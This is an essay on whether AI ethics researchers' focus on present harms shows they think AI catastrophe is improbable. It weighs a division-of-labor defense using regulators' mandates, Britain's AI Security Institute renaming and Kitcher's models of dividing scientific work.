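# Division of labor as an explanation for AI ethics researchers' focus on present harms

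## The inference from priorities to probabilities, and the defense against it

AI ethics is research and advocacy mainly on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labor exploitation and unaccountable decisions. AI safety is research and advocacy mainly on preventing highly capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe, through either misuse or loss of human control. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) described the two fields as having "an existing division of labor". Others use the same idea to defend people who work on present harms against some observers' suspicion that they do so because they think extinction from AI very unlikely. They reply that these people simply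 have other jobs and skills.

A bias study is a typical project in AI ethics. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face, and found that the programs failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A safety researcher is more likely to test, for example, whether a language model can give usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or whether it pursues goals of its own across many situations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that both kinds of work belong to one field because both aim to reduce harm from AI. They admit that safety researchers often speak and act as if only catastrophes from future systems mattered.

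The labels are contested. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it targets. But the labels are still used, and they match a real separation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts them "for the sake of convenience". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp.

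### The quarrel of 2023

The two communities had been at odds for years, but two open letters in the spring of 2023 made their quarrel widely known. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. The four did not welcome the citation. Margaret Mitchell, one of them, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the four asked regulators to concentrate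 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on May 30. In a single sentence, it called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In June a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, sided with the critics. That October the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, and two campaign groups gathered more than 100 signatories for a letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They complained that his coming AI safety summit focused on remote risks while people were already being fired by algorithms and unfairly profiled for loans. Many of the critics charged that talk of extinction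 distracts from present harms.

### The inference

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, whether or not they ever state it. Some AI ethicists have made their credence in extinction from AI clear, and Häggström quotes a few who dismiss the idea outright. Most of the others have not stated theirs, so observers have only their silence as evidence. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and brought the two together. The model placed 95.4 percent of the papers in the lowest category, "disengagement."

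Bristow and colleagues nevertheless describe the ethics side's beliefs in general terms. They say that arguably one of the root differences between the camps is how likely they think out-of-control AI is, and that the ethics side considers the probability negligible, if not zero, in the foreseeable future. They give no survey figures for this. Someone trying to reach the same conclusion from conduct alone could reason as follows.

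1. Human extinction would be enormously worse than any harm that AI causes now.
2. Someone who thought extinction from AI at all likely would therefore give it priority in their work.
3. AI ethics researchers, and the regulators and civil-society groups who share their concerns, give priority to present harms.
4. So they think extinction from AI very unlikely.

Safety papers mention hiring discrimination about as rarely as ethics papers mention extinction, yet no one concludes that safety researchers think discrimination never happens. The difference is the size of the stakes in step 1. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the journal's editorial, state the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They take commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million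 flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from a technology that could end the species. If someone follows this rule and still ignores extinction from AI, their credence in it must be below about one in ten million, which is a surprisingly strong conclusion to draw from a list of publications.

But Price and Connelly were telling editors how they should treat a risk. Such a rule shows what people believe only if they follow it. Leaving a risk to somebody else is also different from ignoring it, though a publication list looks the same in both cases.

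Some people do accept step 2. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that having the wrong skills is probably a good excuse for not switching to AI only in rare cases, since the field needs such a wide range of people. On this view, even most biologists should switch. But the advice is for longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, and specifically for those who want to do as much good as they can, so it would be odd to infer a labor lawyer's beliefs from it if she has never accepted it.

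Critics of the extinction statement have also used this pattern of argument. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked whether its signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads who signed should have shut down their data centers at once. Because this had not happened, Lazar and his co-authors concluded that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. But a chief executive may have other reasons for keeping the data centers on, and step 2 has the same flaw.

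Lazar and his co-authors are awkward cases for the inference. They allowed that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but still ranked other AI risks above it because they considered them equally important and much more urgent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* similarly recommended in 2025 that researchers and policymakers give most of their time to the more urgent risks, but added that policymakers must still understand the existential one. Neither piece gives a probability. The word "urgent" may well reflect a belief that catastrophe is unlikely soon, so these cases weaken the inference from priority to probability but don't refute it.

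### The defense

Proponents of the division-of-labor defense challenge step 2 in a different way. They grant that extinction would be enormously bad and that the people in question work on present harms.

1. What people work on depends on their mandates and their expertise, as well as on how bad and how likely they think each danger is. (A mandate is the set of tasks that law, a charter, a mission or the terms of a grant give to an institution.)
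2. The mandates and expertise of people in AI ethics point to present harms.
3. They would point there whether these people's credence in catastrophe was high or low.
4. So the focus on present harms is poor evidence of a low credence.

The claim in step 3 is a matter of degree. Suppose 90 percent of people with a low credence in catastrophe would work on present harms, but only 10 percent of people with a high credence would. Learning that someone works on present harms would then multiply the odds that they have a low credence by nine. If the shares were 90 and 80 percent, it would raise those odds by only an eighth. These figures are invented, but the defender's whole case is that the second pair is closer to the truth. Even if the defender is right, this wouldn't show that AI ethics researchers think catastrophe is likely. Their credence would be unknown, and an observer would have to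 ask them or read what they have written about it.

The usual parallel is with medicine. Nobody infers from a cardiologist's schedule that she thinks cancer is rare. She trained to treat hearts, the hospital hired her to do that, and oncologists treat the patients with tumors. The parallel makes the defense look a little stronger than it is, because everybody already knows what doctors believe about cancer without checking their schedules. Well-informed people disagree enormously about extinction from AI, so an observer has more reason to look for clues in researchers' priorities.

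Suppose the oncologist upstairs leaves and no hospital in the region has another. The cardiologist's schedule still isn't evidence of how common she thinks cancer is, because her training and contract haven't changed. She may be right to carry on exactly as before, since a heart specialist who takes up chemotherapy untrained could easily kill someone. But she now has to justify that choice, which she didn't have to do while the oncologist was there.

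### Explaining a choice and justifying it

The defense can mean either that division of labor explains why people work on what they do or that it justifies their choice.

Evidence for testing the explanation can come from statutes, job descriptions, grant terms and careers, and best of all from people whose mandate changed while their beliefs stayed the same. The explanation doesn't require anyone else to be working on catastrophic risk. An inspector who checks hiring software because her agency's statute requires it doesn't need an opinion about the work of AI safety laboratories. Justifying the focus on present harms requires evidence of how much good a person does by staying in her field and how much she would do by moving to catastrophic risk. The good she would do by moving seems to depend on how many capable people already work on that risk.

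The explanation and the justification can each hold without the other. A researcher may study bias only because she thinks extinction is a fantasy. Division of labor then doesn't explain her focus, but she may still be well placed to do that work. An official may follow a bad mandate exactly, in which case the mandate explains the official's focus without justifying it. People who offer the defense in conversation tend to slide from the explanation, which is often easy to believe, to the justification, which needs more argument.

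### Scholars, regulators and civil-society groups

Mandates and expertise affect a professor, an official and a campaigner quite differently, though defenders usually speak as if they affected everyone the same way.

Scholars choose their topics, though not with complete freedom. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert. A bias researcher who turned to AI safety in mid-career would leave behind much of her standing and most of her co-authors. This explains why she stays in her field much better than why she entered it, and the inference from priorities to probabilities may still hold for that first choice. A graduate student who thought catastrophe likely might have trained in AI safety instead, so expertise in bias may itself be partly the result of a low credence in catastrophe. How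 well expertise explains a scholar's focus therefore depends on why she acquired it.

This worry mostly doesn't apply to regulators, because legislators set their tasks. A data-protection official who worries about extinction handles the same files as a colleague who doesn't. The explanatory reading is most convincing here, though the same question then arises about the beliefs of the legislators who wrote the statute.

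Civil-society groups have missions to follow and funders to answer to. The three organizers of the 2023 letter to Sunak described their work in the announcement: the TUC, whose unions have 5.5 million members, exists to improve working life; Open Rights Group promotes privacy and free expression; and Connected by Data wants communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. A reader could have predicted from these descriptions that the letter would deal with algorithmic dismissal and biometric surveillance, without knowing how probable any signatory thought any risk was. But these missions don't fully explain the letter, because the signatories also called existential risks "remote" and objected to the attention the government was giving them. A cardiologist's job is to treat hearts, but if she tells the hospital to spend less time on cancer, she is expressing a view about cancer,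 or at least about how well the hospital already treats it.

A hospital also has an administrator, who notices when there is no oncologist. Bristow and colleagues suggest something similar for governments, with different departments responsible for different concerns about AI. Someone would have to list those departments, but no one makes such a list for the world's universities, agencies and charities as a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe what they call compartmentalized coexistence, "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", and warn that important problems can fall outside every compartment. Price and Connelly went further in 2023, arguing that the institutions that ought to judge existential risk from AI did not yet exist, and that until they did, the responsibility had to fall on others with influence over the discussion, including scientific journals.

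The inference from priorities to probabilities attributes to AI ethics researchers a belief they may not hold, that catastrophe is very unlikely. They can reply that preventing catastrophe is someone else's job, but they may then need to be sure that other people have the danger under control.

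## How mandates decide what regulators and civil-society groups work on

Public agencies are the easiest place to check whether mandates explain a focus on present harms, because anyone can look up what an agency has to do. If the explanation is right, an agency's mandate determines its agenda, whatever its staff believe about catastrophe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation shows how this could work. Since 2018, every EU country has enforced this privacy law through at least one data-protection authority, and the law regulates these authorities in some detail.

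### From the statute to the case file

Article 57 gives each authority 22 tasks. The authority must "monitor and enforce" the regulation and handle complaints from people who think a company or public body has misused their data. The last task is a catch-all, but it covers only "any other tasks related to the protection of personal data".

A data protection authority's tasks determine whom it hires and what information it can obtain. Article 53 requires its members to have experience and skills "in particular in the area of the protection of personal data", so an expert on runaway AI has little reason to apply. Article 58 lets it demand any information "necessary for the performance of its tasks". That covers the applicants' records on which a company trained its hiring software, but probably not the company's tests of whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. Article 59 requires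 each authority to publish an annual report, which may list the types of infringement it learned of and the measures it took. Neither category covers a reduction in the risk of human extinction.

A data protection official who thinks catastrophe is likely can do little about it in that role, because complaints keep arriving. If the authority doesn't update a complainant within three months, Article 78 of the GDPR lets that person go to court.

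Other agencies have shorter instructions. Under the Equality Act 2006, Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission must "work towards the elimination of unlawful discrimination". The US Congress has "empowered and directed" the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prevent unfair competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. So the British commission can pursue an employer whose software screens out older applicants, and the FTC can pursue a company that lies about what its chatbot does.

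A grant can limit a charity's work much as a statute limits a regulator's. Suppose a foundation pays a digital-rights group for two years to audit the software that decides welfare claims. The group hires auditors, asks welfare offices for their records and reports its findings to the foundation. A general mission may be a much weaker constraint. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, works to ensure that data and AI benefit society. Preventing human extinction would surely fit that mission. If the institute gives more attention to bias, the reason must be something narrower, perhaps the terms of its grants or perhaps its leaders' view of which dangers are real. Open Rights Group, whose mission is privacy and free expression, can more fairly cite its mission to explain a focus on present harms.

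### The EU's division of duties

The EU has written a division of labor into its AI Act, which has applied to AI products in stages since 2024. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Legally, the office is the European Commission acting in this field (marked-up statute in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies that develop the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office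 sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its small evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

Under the amended Article 77 of the European Union's AI Act, equality bodies, data-protection authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about an AI system where this is "necessary for effectively fulfilling their mandates within the limits of their jurisdiction". They request it from the national market surveillance authority, which checks products for compliance and must get the documentation from the company if it doesn't already have it. An equality body can use this power to see how a company tested its hiring software for bias. If it asked for the same company's test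 results on biological weapons, the surveillance authority could reasonably refuse, because the equality body doesn't need those results to enforce discrimination law.

The AI Office also has to deal with present harms. Article 75 puts it in sole charge of supervising most applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. If such an application discriminates in breach of the Act, the AI Office handles the case alongside its work on loss of control.

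Enforcement is not equally far along on the two sides. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These rules will make companies keep records of how they looked for bias. For another year, the rights authorities can request documents that many companies don't yet have to write. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Niestadt had described the same delays in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a March briefing for the European Parliament. The postponement doesn't show that the EU's lawmakers think discrimination by software is improbable.

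### Lina Khan's 15 percent

Statutes set out what officials must do, but finding out what they believe requires asking them. In 2023 an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, how likely she thought AI was to end in catastrophe, and she reportedly said about 15 percent.

Nothing in her agency's work on AI suggested this. In December 2023 the FTC moved to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods. The next month it opened an inquiry into large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. These are ordinary uses of consumer and competition law. Someone who saw only the agency's cases and assumed that Khan followed Price and Connelly's rule about ignoring risks would have put her credence below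 one in ten million. Her reported answer was 1.5 million times that threshold. She may have meant something milder than extinction, since people use the question loosely, but that would hardly explain so large a difference.

One case is enough to refute the claim that nobody with a high credence in catastrophe would spend their working life on present harms, but it doesn't show how common such people are. The division-of-labor explanation requires most worried people in comparable jobs to behave as Khan did, and one agency chair can't establish that. She also isn't a random sample, because interviewers put questions about catastrophe to famous people rather than to the staff of equality bodies.

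The case also does not show whether the FTC's mandate caused Khan's focus. She became known in 2017 for a law-journal article on Amazon's market power, so she would probably have pursued large technology companies in any job that let her. A better test would look at people whose mandate changed while their beliefs stayed the same.

### The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute

Something close to this test took place in Britain. Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the most advanced AI systems. Sunak wanted it to cover everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced at the Munich Security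 Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", a change of mandate that presumably left its scientists' own views about bias unchanged.

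People disagree about how much the renaming changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on social harms, including the danger that AI would reinforce biases in transport or emergency services. If Meyer is right, ministers ended a line of research by announcement, as the defender's account of mandates predicts. The case supports that account less well if Kyle and Hogarth are right, because staff had mostly worked on security even when the remit included bias. Both versions are probably partly true, in that bias was a small part of the institute's work and the new remit removed it. Neither version involves anyone at the institute ceasing to believe that AI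 systems discriminate.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless thought the change reflected what the government believed, or at least how it ranked its concerns. He told Meyer that the government appeared to be signaling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. He warned that a range of harms could go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for them "if not in AISI". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a downgrade of ethical considerations.

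The AI Now Institute, an American research group known for its criticism of the AI industry, had a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, didn't mention bias in the group's statement. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using advanced models in defense. But she warned that superficial checks could lead evaluators to declare these systems safe too early, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day. Someone who thought AI Now was concerned only with bias would not have predicted this objection, so an organization's reputation is a poor guide to the scope of its mandate.

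Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias now, and had no reply when the article came out. Kyle gave an answer ten days later in a written statement, reproduced in the House of Lords version of UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He described security as the team's "essential remit" and said his department dealt with bias and discrimination "in other places". Kyle (2025) made the same argument in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Both texts name two of these places: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of dealing with bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning the testing and certification that let buyers trust an AI product.

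Kyle, the minister, used the division-of-labor defense in reverse, to explain why a safety body would leave bias to others. Unlike most people who make this defense, he said who the others were, so people could check.

Kyle's answer holds up only in part. A program that helps people invent remedies for bias doesn't monitor the systems already in use. Assurance could do that, but the plan relied largely on private firms to provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe a 2025 government roadmap for building this market, with an £11 million fund for new technologies. In November 2026 they were still urging the government to let the institute help firms become trusted providers, arguing that no other public body was better placed. Kyle could have strengthened his answer by naming the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information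 Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection authority. Both have statutory duties that apply when AI discriminates or misuses personal data. Even they don't fully replace what the critics had hoped for, since they lack the institute's early access to new models.

### Discretion and lobbying

Mandates rarely determine everything an organization works on. The FTC can treat a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A chatbot that taught its users to make explosives might well qualify, and a developer that lied about its safety tests would be deceiving its customers. Khan could have made such cases her priority. The FTC's statute therefore explains why the agency pursued companies over their treatment of consumers and competitors, but not why it took up facial recognition in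 drugstores before chatbots that could teach people to make explosives.

The British institute's scientists have also kept some freedom to choose what they study. Meyer counted AI's potential to manipulate public opinion among the social harms that the institute had studied before it was renamed. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute's website featured its large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which had been published in *Science*. Officials may regard persuasion as a security matter, but in that case the word "security" doesn't limit the research much.

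An organization can also have a task without being able to carry it out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute's remit did not change, but it regained access only after 17 days.

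Governments rewrite mandates often enough that they shouldn't be treated as fixed. In June 2025 the United States followed Britain in dropping "safety" from the name of its AI institute, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri want ministers to widen the British institute's remit again, which they say would take a conscious political decision.

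The people who work under a mandate often help write it. Before EU lawmakers adopted the Omnibus, the EU's two data-protection bodies issued a joint opinion on it. According to Mondaq, they stressed that national data-protection authorities needed a clear role alongside the AI Office. Civil-society groups lobbied too. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a post by a European organization that defends civic freedoms, reports that some of the most dangerous proposals were dropped during the negotiations but that the final deal still weakened fundamental-rights protections.

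Such requests are better evidence of what an institution cares about than its daily work, because its mandate dictates that work but doesn't settle what it asks for when lawmakers are revising the mandate. The evidence is still weak for the data-protection bodies, because the Commission consults them about data protection. It is stronger for campaigners, who could have asked for anything, including more staff for the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil-society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the AI Act. That would include the rules on systemic risk, though a group could sign such an appeal only because it wants the high-risk rules enforced.

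A new mandate can also require someone from the ethics side to work on catastrophic risk. In the same month, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected as one of its two chairs Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group. At the same meeting, the AI Office briefed members on AI incidents and the automation of AI research. Lázaro Cabrera will have to deal with such subjects for two years, regardless of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

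Mandates explain the least about academics' choice of topics. A professor's contract typically requires her to teach and publish but lets her choose what to study. If she wins a grant to study bias in emergency services, she has something like a mandate until the money runs out. Then she chooses what to apply for next from what funders are offering. She may have good reasons to choose bias again, but they will have more to do with her expertise or beliefs than with anyone's instructions.

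### The people who set the mandates

A scientist at the AI Security Institute who is asked why she doesn't study bias can answer that it is outside the institute's remit. That fully explains her conduct, whether or not her role excuses it. Kyle could not give this answer, because he had announced the remit himself. He had to say either that bias mattered less or that someone else was dealing with it. He said the second outright and came close to saying the first when he told Onwurah that the institute would instead study "the most serious risks posed by the technology".

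An equality body can cite the AI Act to explain why it doesn't inspect models for dangerous capabilities, but the lawmakers who passed the Act must defend that division of work on its merits. They can cite one limit on their own mandate. The EU treaties, which the member states' governments negotiated, leave national security to the member states, so the Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. A national parliament has far fewer such limits.

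A foundation's trustees choose what it funds. If they pay only for research on fairness, grantees can point to the terms of their grants to explain their focus, but the trustees wrote those terms. They may have done so because they know the subject well, because they believe other donors already pay for work on catastrophic risk, or because they think catastrophe is too unlikely to justify funding. An observer therefore has more reason to infer beliefs about the probability of catastrophe from the trustees' priorities than from their grantees', although either of the first two reasons could also explain the trustees' choice.

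In a small organization, the same person can set the mission and work under it. A researcher who joins DAIR can explain her work on exploitative labor practices by pointing to DAIR's mission, but Gebru has to defend the mission itself because she founded the organization.

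## How expertise can justify working on the less dangerous problem

Professors and institute founders seldom have a mandate to cite as the reason for their focus, but they can cite their expertise. A bias researcher might say that she considers catastrophe the greater danger but does more good in the field she knows. Philosophers of science have worked out some of the conditions under which such reasoning is sound. They began with a simpler case, in which everyone has the same goal and agrees about the odds.

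### One molecule and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so they all use X-rays. In Kitcher's story only guesswork could have revealed the structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

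An invented example shows what they should have done. Suppose that, with unlimited staff, X-rays would succeed with probability 0.6 and guesswork with probability 0.3, and that each chemist added to a method halves the gap between its current chance of success and that maximum. With n chemists, X-rays then succeed with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and guesswork with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If, as Kitcher assumes, at most one of the methods can work, the overall chance of success is the sum of the two. Three chemists can be divided between the methods in four ways.

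| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists on guesswork | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.2625 |

Under the best division, two chemists work on X-rays and one guesses, although she thinks X-rays are twice as promising. A third chemist on X-rays would add only 0.075 to the chance of success, while the first one on guesswork adds 0.15. These increases are the marginal values of her work, meaning the good it adds given what others already do. Effective Altruism Concepts' *thinking at the margin* warns against confusing marginal value with average value. The two chemists on X-rays contribute an average of 0.225 each, which is more than the guesser does, but she would still lower the group's chances by joining them.

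This chemist's use of toy models doesn't mean that she has no faith in X-rays. It would be reasonable to infer that about a chemist working alone, who does best with X-rays (0.30 against 0.15). Kitcher similarly argues that pursuing a theory you consider inferior begins to look rational only when other people are pursuing the better one.

He also derived the best division for any number of people. If N chemists are available, the number on the better method should be

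(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances with unlimited staff, ln is the natural logarithm, and k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra effort. In this example k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula puts two of three chemists on X-rays. With 101 chemists it puts 51 on X-rays and leaves 50 for a method that everyone considers half as good.

The formula gives the division of labor a community needs, but people may join the minority for other reasons. One of Kitcher's historical examples is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Geology benefited from his stubbornness. But du Toit worked on drift because he believed in it, so anyone who inferred his belief from his work would have been right.

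### Working for credit

Kitcher asked whether selfish scientists might divide themselves between methods better than high-minded ones. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each chemist then wants a method with good prospects and few rivals. With the probabilities above, 30 chemists would settle at 20 on X-rays and 10 on guesswork. Their chance of success would then be almost 0.90, compared with 0.60 if all used X-rays.

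Selfishness doesn't always work so well. Among three chemists, the one who guesses has a 0.15 chance of the prize. If she joins the other two on X-rays, her chance rises to 0.175, a third of the method's 0.525 chance of success, so she moves and the group does worse. She compares her share of each method's chance of success, but the group needs her to compare how much her work would add to each. The two comparisons lead to similar results in a large community but not in a small one.

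Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extended Kitcher's idea to science's actual reward system, in which whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and rivals get none, however close they were. He argued that this rule allocates researchers efficiently where a second success would bring society little extra benefit. According to Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, he reasoned that scientists weigh a research program's odds of success against the credit they can expect if it succeeds. The most promising program therefore attracts the most people, but not everyone.

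Rubin and Schneider doubt that credit works so simply. In their simulations, two scientists make the same discovery independently, and news of it spreads through a network of colleagues. When one scientist belonged to a long-established group and the other to an equally competent group that had entered the field later, the scientist from the established group won the credit in about 42 percent of contests and lost it in about 17 percent. The rest were ties. If credit goes to the well connected, it is a poorer guide to where researchers are needed.

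Strevens's condition also fits AI ethics badly. After one team shows that a company's face-recognition program fails on darker-skinned women, a team that tests another company's program will get less credit, but the people that program misidentifies benefit just as much from the test. In AI safety, nobody can give researchers credit for preventing a catastrophe that never happened. So even if competition for credit divides chemists well between two methods, we have little reason to expect it to divide researchers well between AI ethics and AI safety.

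Credit is more useful for explaining why people stay where they are. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who can leave their usual work and race to solve a problem they all consider important. Whoever enters pays a fixed cost for learning the techniques and equipping a laboratory, and also gives up the rewards of her usual work. In one example, three linguists, Alice, Bob and Carol, consider trying to decipher a Paleolithic inscription. Solving it is worth 20 units of reward, and entering costs four. If Alice and Bob, the two strongest, are already in the race, Carol would expect to lose about 0.8 units by joining, so she stays out. If Bob dropped out, she would expect to gain about 0.3 units by joining.

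Carol never changes her mind about how important the inscription is. Her choice depends on her ability, what entry requires of her and what Bob does. This supports the explanatory reading of the division-of-labor defense, because a bias researcher could stay out of AI safety for the same reasons. It doesn't support the justifying reading, because Carol is weighing her own rewards, and Bergstrom and colleagues point out that such choices need not be good for society.

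### Comparative advantage

Kitcher's chemists are interchangeable, but most people who defend a focus on present harms appeal to differences in skill. Economists call the relevant difference comparative advantage. A person has it in the task where her skill compares best with other people's, even if someone else is better at every task.

Suppose an experienced auditor can do ten bias audits a year or five tests of whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals. A recent chemistry graduate can do two audits or four tests. The auditor is better at both, but she gives up two audits for each test she does, while the graduate gives up only half an audit. If a test is worth the same as an audit, the auditor should do audits and the graduate should do tests. Together they then complete 14 pieces of work a year, compared with seven if they swap.

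This division is best only if a test is worth between half an audit and two audits. If a test is worth three audits, the auditor does more good with five tests than with ten audits, so both people should do tests. Comparative advantage therefore can't justify the auditor's choice without an estimate of how much each kind of work is worth. Diminishing returns support her choice somewhat, because researchers probably learn less from the tenth test of the same model than from the first.

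The auditor's advantage may also be smaller than she thinks. Someone who can design a fair test of hiring software already has some of the skills needed to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A safety organization with no lawyers could benefit more from hiring a discrimination lawyer than another programmer.

### The value of one more researcher

X-rays and guesswork are two routes to one result, whereas AI ethics and AI safety try to prevent different harms. Kitcher mentions the larger problem of dividing scientists between fields in his closing pages, and adds that the difficulty of retraining may interfere with a good division. Comparing two fields requires some measure of the good that one more researcher would do in each. A simple one is

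p × S × t × a / N

Here p is the probability of the harm, S is the stakes, or how bad the harm would be, and t is tractability, the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in work would solve. The variable a is the researcher's skill at this work relative to an average researcher in the field, and N is the number of people already working on the problem.

The formula closely resembles one that effective altruists use to choose careers and causes. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 Effective Altruism Forum post criticizing this framework, explains how the first three combine. Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved, solvability is the percent solved per percent increase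 in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases the resources. Their product is the good done per extra person or dollar. The formula above splits scale into probability and stakes and counts personal fit as skill.

Dividing by N assumes that progress grows logarithmically with the number of people in a field, so that equal percentage increases in people solve equal shares of the problem. Going from 100 people to 200 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more person is a 1 percent increase for a field of 100 but only a 0.1 percent increase for a field of 1,000, so the newcomer would do ten times as much good in the smaller field. In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt recalls an argument that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly logarithmically.

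The assumption can fail in a very small field. Kitcher also considered methods that make slow progress until they have a critical mass of workers. If a method follows the curve he used for such cases and needs 40 people to reach its full potential, the 20th person adds about 20 times as much as the first, although the formula would give the first person the greater value. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) gives a reason returns might rise with numbers. When more scientists adopt the same theory, they can specialize in narrower problems and develop specialized tools.

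When a tiny new field needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who leaves bias research to join it may achieve almost nothing, but a laboratory director who moves 20 people at once may achieve a great deal. Kitcher thought that this kind of local autocracy could make science more flexible. Because directors have this power, "I would make no difference on my own" is a weaker excuse for the founder of an institute than for a postdoctoral researcher.

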